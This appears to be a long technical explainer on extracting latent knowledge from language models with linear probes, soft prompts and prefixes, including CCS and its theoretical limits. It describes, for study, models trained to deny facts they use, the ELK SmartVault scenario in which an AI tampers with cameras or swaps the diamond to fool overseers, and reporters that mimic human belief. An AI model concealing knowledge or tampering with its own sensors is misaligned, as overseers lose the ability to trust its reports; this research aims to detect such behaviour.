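# Linear probes and prefix search as ways to extract latent knowledge from language models

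## Latent knowledge, linear probes and prefix search

Linear probes and prefix search are two ways to extract latent knowledge from a language model, meaning information that the model holds in some usable form, whether or not its answers express it. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a model computes internally and outputs a label such as true or false, without changing the model. Prefix search looks for ordinary text or a block of trained numbers to place before a question so that the model's own answers meet some condition, such as matching the known answers or never affirming both a claim and its negation.

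Ordinary training can produce a model whose answers do not match the information it holds. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate human writing may reproduce common misconceptions, and that a model trained to produce text that human raters like may make errors the raters cannot detect. Such a model may still represent the truth internally, because tracking it is useful in many tasks. Developers can also create this mismatch deliberately. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) presents models built to use a fact in their replies but deny it when asked, so that researchers can practise extracting it.

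### From text to activations to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). A text of *l* tokens becomes a table with *l* rows and, in a large model, several thousand columns. The table passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention copies information into each position from earlier positions, and another operation transforms each position's vector separately. The layers add their results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. A token's vector at a given layer is its activation, written *a(x)* for an input *x*.

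After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activation to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. This list of probabilities for the next token is the model's only output. To write a sentence, a program picks a token from the list, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking a model "Is Sting a police officer?" The model gives the next token "yes" a probability of 0.70, "no" 0.20 and "he" 0.02. Its most likely answer is wrong, because Sting is a musician who sang in a band called The Police. A linear probe on the same model's activations gives the answer "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct.

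### The linear probe

The probe that produces such a number has the form

*p(x) = sigmoid(w · a(x) + b)*

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and *w · a(x)* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The constant *b* shifts the total, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any total *z* to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and the probe's 0.1 for "yes" corresponds to a total of about −2.2. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that researchers have used such probes to recover syntactic structure, facts and sentiment. It also describes the hypothesis behind the choice of a linear form, which is that models arrange concepts in an approximately linear way.

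To fit a probe with labels, Liu and colleagues take a training set of other questions, each paired with an answer labeled correct or incorrect. They run each pair through the model and keep the last token's activation. Then they adjust *w* and *b* by logistic regression, which lowers the average of −log *p* over the correct pairs and −log(1 − *p*) over the incorrect ones. The model's weights stay frozen. For the Sting question, the researcher runs the text twice, once ending in "yes" and once in "no", scores both activations with the trained probe and takes the answer with the higher score.

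Two such completions of one question make a contrast pair, and many probing methods work on the difference between their activations. The most obvious difference is which word comes last, so Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" completions from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" completions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) follows the same procedure and scores a question by how much further the "Yes" activation lies along *w* than the "No" activation after this subtraction.

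A researcher also has to choose which layer to probe. Burns and colleagues use the last layer by default, though they sometimes got better results from the middle of the network. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fits a separate probe on every layer and compares them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The paper then selects the earliest layer whose margin over 0.5 is at least 95 per cent of the best layer's margin.

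Linear probes are kept simple as a safeguard, since a weighted sum can do little reasoning of its own. But this simplicity doesn't show whether the information a probe finds in an activation influences the model's answers. Liu and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on a feature the model doesn't use, and can fail on one it does.

### Four kinds of prefix

With a prefix, the readout is the model's own probability of "Yes" or "No". Canavan and colleagues subtract the log probability of "No" from that of "Yes". For Sting, the score in favour of "yes" is log 0.70 − log 0.20, or about 1.25. Prefix search keeps this calculation the same and varies what the model processes before the question.

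The simplest prefix is written text, such as an instruction or a description of the speaker. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) discusses an experiment on questions whose most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. Under a default prompt, the models preferred the wrong answers, and larger models did so more than small ones. A prompt describing an author who wants to give truthful answers raised the share of true answers to 58 per cent. We cannot tell from the prompt alone whether the model lacked the facts for the other 42 per cent or the prompt failed to elicit them.

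In-context examples are questions with answers, placed before the question of interest. Using several is called few-shot prompting, and using none is called zero-shot prompting. For the Sting question, a few-shot prefix might contain a dozen other questions about musicians' jobs, each followed by the correct "Yes" or "No". The model picks up the pattern from its input, with no change to its weights. Searching over these prefixes means trying different examples or different labels for them.

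Searching over wording is awkward because words are discrete, so a word can't be moved slightly toward a better one. Soft prompts make the search continuous, as the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) puts it. A soft prompt is a set of trainable vectors placed before the input's word embeddings, and these vectors need not match any real word. *Scaled Prompt-Tuning for Few-Shot Natural Language Generation* (2023) describes a soft prompt as *k* vectors stacked on top of the input's *l* embeddings, and the model processes all *k + l* rows as if they were text. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, learned such vectors from labelled examples by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how a small change in each trainable number would change the error.

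Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, sets out the training loop. For a yes-no task it would run as follows:

1. Insert the soft prompt before a training question whose answer is known.
2. Run the model and compute the loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer.
3. Hold every weight of the model fixed, pass the error signal back through all the layers to the soft prompt, and adjust only those vectors.

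After many rounds, the researcher puts the same vectors in front of "Is Sting a police officer?" and reads the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". If the search has worked, "No" now has the higher probability, even though the Sting question was not used in training.

In one of Nordby's tests, a model with 410 million parameters had to repeatedly output a single token. Its loss was 19.8 with no soft prompt, 0.158 with one trained vector and 0.0003 with four. On ordinary next-token prediction over its original training data, which the model had already been trained to do, 64 vectors did not help (the loss was 2.64 without them and 2.66 with them). Nordby proposes using the number of vectors a behaviour requires to measure how far it is from what the model does by default. Repeating a token is very different from telling the truth, but the contrast suggests that the method is good at activating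 mechanisms the model already has.

The fourth kind of prefix, used in prefix tuning, adds trained vectors to every attention layer (keys and values, the quantities that attention compares and copies) and again leaves the model's weights frozen. Lester and colleagues describe their soft prompts as a simplification of prefix tuning. Nordby notes that the wider access often gives better results on the trained task, but avoids it for that reason, because an intervention on the internal layers is a poorer guide to what the input alone could elicit. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses an attention prefix in place of a probe. It recasts probing tasks as questions and answers and calls the result a "model-free probe", arguing that there is no separate classifier that could learn the task by itself.

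Apart from a rescaling step before the output, a language model computes its final scores for "Yes" and "No" as weighted sums of its last-layer activation, with weights fixed in pretraining. The difference between the scores is therefore also a weighted sum, so the model's own answer works like a linear probe on that layer. Fitting a new probe means finding different weights to apply to the model's activations, without changing the activations themselves. Prefix search keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for a prefix that changes the activations, which may also change what the model represents about the question.

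### Three choices behind every method

Both methods require a researcher to choose a family of readouts, a property that the readout should satisfy, and a search procedure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe one class of probing methods in nearly these terms. The researcher writes down a property that knowledge should have, makes it mathematically precise, and searches for a feature that has it. Prefix search also fits this description if each prefix is treated as a candidate readout.

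| Method | Readouts to search | Property | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Directions in the activations of one layer | Scores match labels | Logistic regression |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Directions in the activations of one layer | Confident, opposite scores on contrast pairs | Gradient descent without labels |
| Few-shot prompting | Sets of worked examples | Examples carry the right labels | Selection of examples |
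| Soft prompt | Vectors before the input | Answers match labels | Backpropagation through the frozen model |
| Internal coherence maximization (ICM) | Sets of labels for the questions | Labels are consistent and predict one another | Search over label sets |

The property can come from labels on the task of interest. Labels are the most direct source, but the least available where it matters, because someone must already know the answers. Canavan and colleagues therefore treat probes and few-shot prompts with true labels as ceilings, to show how much a method loses by working without those labels.

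When people cannot check the answers to hard questions, researchers usually fit a method to labels on easier questions that people can check, then use it on the hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. Canavan and colleagues fit a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and apply it to harder material, including solutions to school mathematics problems. Mallen and colleagues treat the easiest quarter of each dataset as easy and the hardest quarter as hard; for addition, they measure difficulty by the size of the smaller number. The labels determine what the readout does on the easy questions but not on the rest.

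Methods based on consistency need no labels. CCS, introduced by Burns and colleagues, uses the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the answer to a clear-cut question. It fits a probe whose scores for the two completions add up to about 1, with an extra loss term that rules out the trivial solution of scoring everything 0.5. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces ICM, a counterpart for prompting. ICM searches for a set of labels that do not contradict one another and that the model can predict well from each other, meaning that each label is probable given all the other labelled questions as context. In the original work, the model is then trained on these labels, but they can also serve as in-context examples.

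Label-based and consistency-based methods differ less sharply than the terms "supervised" and "unsupervised" imply. Hänni, writing for a team that tried to generalize CCS, treats each label as one more property that the readout must satisfy. On this view, methods lie on a scale set by how many properties they need. A concept that a few properties can identify is probably natural for the model, but one that needs thousands of labels may be natural only to the person who wrote them. Even CCS needs more than consistency, because requiring opposite scores doesn't determine which end means "true". Mallen and colleagues use a labelled validation set to decide.

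### What an extractor might return

Suppose a search finds a readout that gives the right answer about Sting. The readout could be tracking what is true, what the model represents as true, what a human would say, or what a character in the text would say. A well-informed person and a sensible character would both give the true answer to this question, so a correct readout does not show which of these it tracks. The same holds for most questions in most datasets.

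When a model has learned something false, its representation of the truth differs from the truth itself. A method that read out that representation accurately would return the mistake, and a benchmark would count this as a failure of the method. Human opinion also differs from the truth on popular misconceptions and on questions too hard for people to judge.

Characters matter because a language model continues all sorts of text, including text by people who are wrong. Mallen and colleagues trained each of a set of models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name is Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. Given 22 + 59 = 91, the model should therefore output "False" when the name is Alice and "True" when it is Bob. A readout that changes with the name is following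 the character. A prefix that describes a truthful author also works by selecting a character, one who, one hopes, has access to everything the model has learned.

Farquhar and colleagues think that this problem will grow. They expect a highly capable model to simulate many other agents and to represent those agents' beliefs much as it represents its own, so a property such as consistency would fit all of these beliefs. Their argument is conceptual. They tried to show experimentally that CCS can recover the beliefs of simulated people, but the results were too inconsistent. They also find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge they attribute to others, and a search could target that difference. It is also not obvious whether a language model has a view of its own, separate from those of its characters.

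### The Eliciting Latent Knowledge problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out a problem that centres on the distinction between truth and human opinion. Its hypothetical example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage will look just as good.

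The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted what a tampered camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. People can supply answers only for situations simple enough for them to understand, so the reporter has to generalize from those to the others.

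Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that the diamond occupies and reports whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator uses the predictor's knowledge to work out what a person watching the footage would believe, and reports that. In simple situations people believe what is true, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ when the footage is misleading. Any mistake in the human labels favors the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake and so fits the data better than the direct translator.

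This counterexample shows that the strategy is not guaranteed to work. Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that works even in the worst case, so they count a strategy as a failure if they can describe one plausible situation in which it goes wrong. They say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Farquhar and colleagues think a full solution is somewhere between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible", but mostly agree that partial solutions are "hard but possible".

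Probes and prefixes are both candidate reporters for a language model, and either can turn out to be a human simulator. A probe can pick out a direction in the activations that tracks what people would say, and a prefix can lead the model to write what people usually write, which a model trained on human text does readily. Mallen and colleagues measure this problem by testing whether a method still works when the questions change from easy to hard and, at the same time, the context changes from one where the model answers truthfully to one where it does not. With the addition models, they fit a readout on easy sums under Alice's name and test it on hard sums under Bob's.

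## Mathematical analysis of what a probe can read and what a prefix can change

A probe that works on easy sums under Alice's name can fail on hard sums under Bob's because the new activations don't hold the answer in a form the probe can read. A prefix can fail because no change to the input makes the frozen model do the necessary computation. A short calculation for a weighted sum shows the first limit, and one for an attention head shows the second.

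### What a linear probe can read

Suppose that at some layer, only two coordinates of the last token's activation depend on the statement. The first, *a₁*, is 1 if the claim without the word "not" is true and 0 otherwise. The second, *a₂*, is 1 if the statement contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The statement is true when exactly one of these coordinates is 1, a relation called exclusive or (XOR).

| Statement | *a₁* | *a₂* | True? |
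|---|---|---|---|
| Sting is a police officer | 0 | 0 | No |
| Sting is not a police officer | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Sting is a musician | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Sting is not a musician | 1 | 1 | No |

A linear probe computes *w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b* and labels a statement true when the total is positive. The two true statements require *w₂ + b* and *w₁ + b* to be positive, so their sum, *w₁ + w₂ + 2b*, must be positive. The two false statements require *b* and *w₁ + w₂ + b* to be negative, so the same sum must also be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions. A linear probe can therefore label at most three of the four statements correctly, and logistic regression on equal numbers of each statement gives zero weights and assigns every statement a probability of 0.5.

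Suppose that a later layer computes a third coordinate, *a₃ = a₁a₂*, which is 1 only when *a₁* and *a₂* are both 1. The total *a₁ + a₂ − 2a₃ − 0.5* is 0.5 for the true statements and −0.5 for the false ones, so a linear probe gets all four right. The third coordinate adds no information, because it can be computed from *a₁* and *a₂*, but it puts the information into a form that a weighted sum can use. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is absent. If a probe succeeds on new statements, the model has already done most of the computation needed to find the answer, or to find something correlated with it in the data.

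The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. All four statements begin with "Sting", and attention copies information only from earlier positions, so the activation of that first token is identical in all four at every layer. No classifier could use it to tell the statements apart. The text before the statement also changes the activation that the probe receives. The probe doesn't affect the model's computation or answers, because the model never receives the probe's score.

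### One prefix vector in one attention head

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vector at each position *j* it can attend to, which gives a score *sⱼ*. The weight on position *j* is *Aⱼ = e^sⱼ / Z*, where *Z* is the sum of all the *e^sⱼ*. The head's output *t* is the average of the value vectors *vⱼ*, weighted by *Aⱼ*.

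Now put one prefix vector in front, with score *s₀* and value *v₀*. In the first layer, the queries and keys of the question's own tokens (the content) are what they were before, so their scores don't change. Only the denominator does, from *Z* to *Z + e^s₀*. If *α = e^s₀ / (Z + e^s₀)* is the weight that the prefix receives, each content weight becomes *(1 − α)Aⱼ*, and therefore

*new output = α · v₀ + (1 − α) · t*

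Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) derive this result in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and base their account of the limits of prefixes on it.

If two content tokens have weights 0.6 and 0.4, and a prefix receives *α* = 0.5, the content weights fall to 0.3 and 0.2, and their ratio is still 3 to 2. If the tokens' values are the numbers 10 and 0, the output without the prefix is 6. With a prefix value of −2, it becomes 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 6 = 2. The prefix moves the output toward a fixed value, and the question affects only how far it moves. Fine-tuning the query and key weights could make the head give more weight to the second token than the first, which no prefix can do in this layer.

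With *n* prefix vectors, the head adds a mixture of *n* fixed values to a scaled-down *t*. The content weights still shrink by a common factor, but the proportions of the mixture can now vary with the query. In the language models that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, the weights across the trained prefix positions stayed nearly constant whatever the input.

### Effects on later layers

The next layer computes its queries and keys from the changed outputs, so its attention can change in ways that the first layer's cannot. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Without a prefix, the second layer's score between positions *i* and *j* is *tᵢ · H tⱼ*, where *H* is a fixed matrix made from its query and key weights. If a first-layer prefix receives the same weight *α* at every position, the score becomes

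*(1 − α)² tᵢ · H tⱼ + α(1 − α) v₀ · H tⱼ + terms without j*

The terms without *j* are equal for all positions being compared, so they cancel in the softmax. The middle term raises or lowers each position's score by an amount that depends on what that position contains. Suppose the second layer originally gives two tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. With *α* = 0.5, the first term shrinks this difference to 0.10. If the middle term adds 1 to the second token's score, the weights become about 0.29 and 0.71, reversing their order. The prefix still can't change *H*, which determines how the contents of two positions interact, but fine-tuning can.

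Consistent with this, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that trained prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in large language models, with longer prefixes changing them more, yet still performed badly on the tasks. It concludes that the poor performance can't be due to an inability to alter attention. Its analysis also implies that *α* tends to be large when the prefix is long relative to the input and small when the input is long, so a prefix that works before a one-line question may have much less effect before a long document.

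### Selecting a skill and learning a new one

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers whose training they controlled. A model with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91 per cent accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it sorted them into descending order with 85 per cent accuracy, but with a trained prefix instead, its accuracy on descending order was 0 per cent. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

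The result was very different when the model already had the skill. The researchers trained a model with one layer and four heads on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on it to between 90 and 98 per cent. They think the model computes all four solutions in parallel and the prefix selects one by adding a fixed shift to the activations.

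With a prefix, a deeper model with 40 layers could also combine skills. It reached 93 per cent on sorting the digits and then adding one, a task it had never seen. On another new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, it reached only 1 per cent. Petrov and colleagues then used a four-layer model to compare a prefix with LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to a model's weights. With equal numbers of trained parameters, LoRA reached 92 per cent on the counting task and the prefix reached 0.

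They conclude that prefixes can elicit or combine skills from pretraining but can't teach completely new ones. They suggest using prefix tuning as a diagnostic, because if it fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill that the task needs. Their conclusion would be useful for extracting latent knowledge, since a successful prefix would be eliciting something already in the model. But the experiments used toy models and the formal result covers only the attention weights of a single layer, so neither rules out that a prefix could supply the answers itself.

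### Universal approximation

Petrov, Torr and Bibi later proved, in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), that there is a single attention head with fixed weights that can approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired if it receives the right prefix.

The proof spreads control points over the sphere and assigns each one a prefix vector. One part of the vector encodes the point's location, and another encodes the value the function should have there. The head compares an input with all the locations, gives most weight to the nearest ones and outputs the weighted average of their values. It also suppresses the input's attention to itself, which makes *α* in the formula above close to 1, so the output consists almost entirely of values stored in the prefix.

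Petrov set out to prove that prompting has a fundamental limit and ended up proving the opposite. *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025) explains why this result is compatible with the finding that a prefix can't change how the parts of the input attend to one another in a given layer. The universal construction relies instead on how the input attends to the prefix.

The theorem's setting differs from ordinary language models in several ways. The 2024 paper uses weights constructed by hand, despite the word "pretrained" in its title. The proofs ignore limits on numerical precision and require scaling vectors freely, which normalization in real models hinders. The prefix may also have to be extremely long. For inputs with nine coordinates, the smallest case the theorem covers, the upper bound on prefix length grows as the 378th power of 1/error, so halving the error multiplies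 the bound by a number with 114 digits. Shorter prefixes may be enough. Petrov leaves open whether training on internet text produces models with the universal property.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a similar result for a transformer with one attention layer whose weights are random and untrained rather than built by hand. They start with *n* labelled points and compute one soft-prompt vector for each by solving a system of linear equations. Some of the equations make the vector's attention score match the closeness of the input to the labelled point, and one makes its value equal to the label. With random weights, the system almost surely has a solution. The model then performs kernel regression, which predicts a label by averaging the labels of nearby points.

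Accuracy improves with the number of vectors, but more slowly when the data has more dimensions. For a function whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input, halving the squared error takes 4 times as many vectors in two dimensions and 64 times as many in ten, ignoring logarithmic factors. A model with random weights contains no information about any task, so all the information about the function is in the prompt. Training may not find such a prefix, however. *Probing via Prompting* found that trained prefixes did little better on a randomly initialized GPT-2 than always guessing the most common label.

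*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) argues that a model that has learned its training data well treats a prefix as evidence about which of its training tasks it faces. Take a model trained to predict tosses of coins whose biases were uniformly random. After any series of heads and tails, its beliefs about the bias have a single peak. If the coin always has one of two particular biases, the ideal beliefs would have two peaks, which no series of tosses can produce. In experiments, soft prompts improved the predictions but did not overcome this limit, even though they could also steer untrained networks. By the same reasoning, asking for truthful answers in a prefix can work only to the extent that the model learned to imitate a truthful speaker during pretraining.

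### Searching for text prompts

There are also universality theorems for text prompts. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. This too is an existence result, and the prompt has to specify the function.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study text prompts whose length is at most a polynomial in the length of the answers. If the answers have a maximum length, they can build a transformer around a set of questions so that, for any chosen set of answers, some prompt produces those answers. Without that maximum, there are sets of questions for which no transformer of the kind they define can do this. They also prove that very short prompts have little effect on the average loss over a long answer, and that with a very long prompt, the model's output tends not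 to depend on the question. These last two results apply only to long answers, so they don't limit a prompt that asks for "Yes" or "No".

Two other results do apply to yes-no questions. Deciding whether any prompt within a length limit reaches a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. No known algorithm solves all problems of this class efficiently, so failing to find a good prompt is weak evidence that none exists. Yu and colleagues also calculate how many labelled questions are enough to ensure that a prompt performs about as well on new questions from the same source. This number grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, about 183,000 labelled questions guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the success rate on new questions differs by at most ten percentage points. The guarantee covers every possible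 model and the worst possible 20-token prompt, so in practice far fewer questions may be enough. It doesn't apply when the labelled questions are easy and the new ones are hard, because the two sets then come from different sources.

### Size, access and cost

The methods also differ greatly in how many parameters they train. In a model with 32 layers, where activations, keys and values are each 4,096 numbers long, a probe has 4,096 weights and a constant. A soft prompt of 20 vectors has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 parameters. An attention prefix of 20 positions has a key and a value at each position in each layer, which makes 20 × 32 × 2 × 4,096, or about 5.2 million, parameters.

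| Method | Trained numbers | Access needed | Added work per question | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,097 | Activations at one layer | One weighted sum | A score for a given statement |
| Text prompt, 20 tokens | 0 | The model's outputs | 20 more tokens | Any text |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 81,920 | Gradients for the search, then the embedding input | 20 more positions | Any text |
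| Attention prefix, 20 positions | 5,242,880 | Gradients for the search, then every attention layer | 20 more keys and values per layer | Any text |

The three kinds of prefix are increasingly powerful. Any text prompt is also a soft prompt, made of the embeddings of its words, and any soft prompt is also an attention prefix, made of the keys and values that the model would compute from it. The reverse is not true in either case. Petrov and colleagues got 24,426 different completions from LLaMA-7B when they tried each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt. They found 46,812 by varying a single soft-prompt vector, without searching exhaustively. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the attention prefix, reported that training only the embedding-layer vectors gave much worse results than training the full prefix.

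A method that can store many bits may fit the training labels without revealing what the model knows. The labels of 1,000 yes-no questions contain at most 1,000 bits. At 16 bits per number, a soft prompt of 20 vectors can hold about 1.3 million bits and the probe about 65,000, so either could in principle store every training label. A text prompt of 20 tokens can hold only about 312 bits, which is too few. Success on the training questions is therefore no evidence of latent knowledge for the soft prompt or the probe, and researchers have to test both on questions that were not used to train them.

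Fitting a probe takes little compute because the researcher runs the model only once on each training statement, or 1,000 times for 1,000 statements. Training a soft prompt for ten rounds on the same statements takes 10,000 runs, each with a backward pass through the whole model. A search over labels, such as ICM, also runs the model repeatedly. Once the training or search is over, the methods differ little in speed. *Prefix-Tuning* reports that longer prefixes have a negligible effect on speed, since graphics processors handle the prefix positions in parallel.

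Access to the model often determines which method a researcher can use. A researcher who can reach a commercial model only through its public interface can try text prompts but can't fit a probe. Prompts also suit open-ended questions. A model with a suitable prompt can write "musician" when asked for Sting's job. To use a probe, the researcher must first list possible jobs and score a statement about each, so the probe can't return the right job if it isn't on the list.

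### Where only one method works

Suppose a model computes *a₃* at its tenth layer, so a linear probe there can classify all four statements about Sting correctly. Suppose also that the model's output weights are the same for every word in its vocabulary. "Yes" and "No" then receive equal scores whatever the question. A prefix changes activations but not output weights, so no text prompt, soft prompt or attention prefix can make the right answer score higher. Petrov and colleagues give a similar example, in which a layer with weights of zero erases everything the model has computed about the input. Training is unlikely to produce either model but could produce milder versions, in which later layers discard part of what an earlier layer has computed.

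In the opposite case, the model computes *a₃* only when something in the input switches the computation on. The last token's activation contains *a₁*, *a₂* and a switch *g*. The next step calculates *a₃* as *a₁ + a₂ + g − 2*, or as 0 if that total is negative. The model answers "Yes" when *a₁ + a₂ − 2a₃ − 0.5* is positive. An attention head sets *g*, and every token of the statements has the value 0 in that coordinate, so *g* is 0. Then *a₃* is 0 for all four statements, and the model wrongly answers "Yes" to "Sting is not a musician". A linear probe can't correct the mistake at any layer, because only *a₁* and *a₂* vary between the statements.

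Adding one prefix vector with the value 2 in the switch coordinate and a weight of *α* = 0.5 makes the head's output 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. Then *g* is 1, so *a₃* is 1 when *a₁* and *a₂* are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The model now answers all four questions correctly. A probe fitted on activations from runs with this prefix would also succeed, because it could read *a₃*. The prefix adds the same number for every statement, so it can't be storing the answers the way Hsu and Lai's prompts do. The differences between the four answers come entirely from what the model already represented about Sting and the word "not".

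## Mathematical analysis of whether consistency can single out truth

In the examples so far, someone already knew which statements about Sting were true and could fit a probe or a prefix to them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) doesn't use this knowledge and relies instead on the rule that a claim and its negation have opposite truth values. Whether CCS can identify truth this way depends on which other properties of statements also follow the rule.

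### The CCS procedure

Burns and colleagues start with a set of yes-no questions and proceed as follows:

1. Form a contrast pair from each question, and record the activation of each completion.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
3. Fit a probe that gives the "Yes" completion a score *p⁺* and the "No" completion a score *p⁻*. Each score should be the probability that the completion is true.
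4. For each question, average *p⁺* and 1 − *p⁻*, which both estimate the probability that the answer is yes. Sort the questions by whether this average is above 0.5.
5. Decide which of the two groups has the answer "yes".

Subtracting each group's average activation is meant to stop the probe from relying on whether the completion ends in "Yes" or "No". Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 1 after every "Yes" and 0 after every "No". A probe that reads this coordinate can make *p⁺* nearly 1 and *p⁻* nearly 0 for every question, which is perfectly consistent but useless for finding the true answer. The coordinate's averages in the two groups are 1 and 0, so subtracting them leaves 0 everywhere. A coordinate that is 1 for true completions and 0 for false ones remains informative. If half the questions have the answer "yes", its average is 0.5 in both groups, and the subtraction leaves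 0.5 for true completions and −0.5 for false ones.

To fit the probe, Burns and colleagues run gradient descent from ten random starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss. The loss for one question is

*(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The confidence term, on the right, is small when at least one score is close to 0.

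| *p⁺* | *p⁻* | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Because of the confidence term, a probe gets a lower loss by scoring one answer high and the other low than by scoring everything 0.5. But the loss is 0.05 whether the probe gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.2 or the reverse. A probe that tracks the truth therefore has exactly the same loss as one that swaps its two scores for every question.

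CCS therefore needs a last step to decide which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues tried both ways of labeling the groups and reported the more accurate one, which takes one bit of information from the test labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Sting is a musician" and "Sting is a police officer" in different groups. One of the two must be false, so "Sting is a musician and a police officer" is false too, and the group it falls into is the false one. This breaks the tie because swapping true and false preserves the rule for negation but not the rule for "and". The method works only if the probe also gives sensible scores to compound sentences.

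### Any classification can have zero loss

Truth and its inverse get the same CCS loss, which is the simplest case of a tie among many features. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove two theorems about this loss in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

For the first theorem, let *h* be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. Define a probe that gives the "Yes" completion the score *h* and the "No" completion the score 1 − *h*. The scores add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One score is 0, so the confidence term is also zero. The average in step 4 is *h*, so the probe sorts the questions as the rule does.

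The rule could be "1 if the question begins with 'Is', and 0 otherwise". This probe answers "yes" to "Is Sting a police officer?" and "no" to "Are cats mammals?". Both answers are wrong, yet the loss is zero. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so a real probe could only get arbitrarily close to zero loss.

The second theorem covers probes with imperfect scores. The original confidence term rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. For example, if a probe has to give every completion the same score, the original loss is lowest at 0.4, an arbitrary value. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a corrected term in the theorem, the square of the smallest of *p⁺*, *p⁻*, 1 − *p⁺* and 1 − *p⁻*.

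Any probe can be altered to give any desired classification without changing its loss, except where the average in step 4 is exactly 0.5. The alteration subtracts both scores from 1 wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, and leaves the other scores alone. This changes *p⁺ + p⁻ − 1* to its negative, which has the same square. The corrected confidence term depends on the same four numbers as before, so it doesn't change either. But the average becomes 1 minus its old value, which flips the answer. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, so the average goes from 0.85 to 0.15 while the corrected loss stays at 0.02.

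The correction turns out not to matter much. Swapping the two scores also flips the answer, and it leaves even the original loss unchanged.

For 600 questions there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible classifications, and the CCS loss is the same for all of them. If CCS finds the correct one, something other than the loss must explain why.

### What a linear probe can express

The probes in these proofs can be any function. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems don't show that training would find such probes, or that a linear probe could express them.

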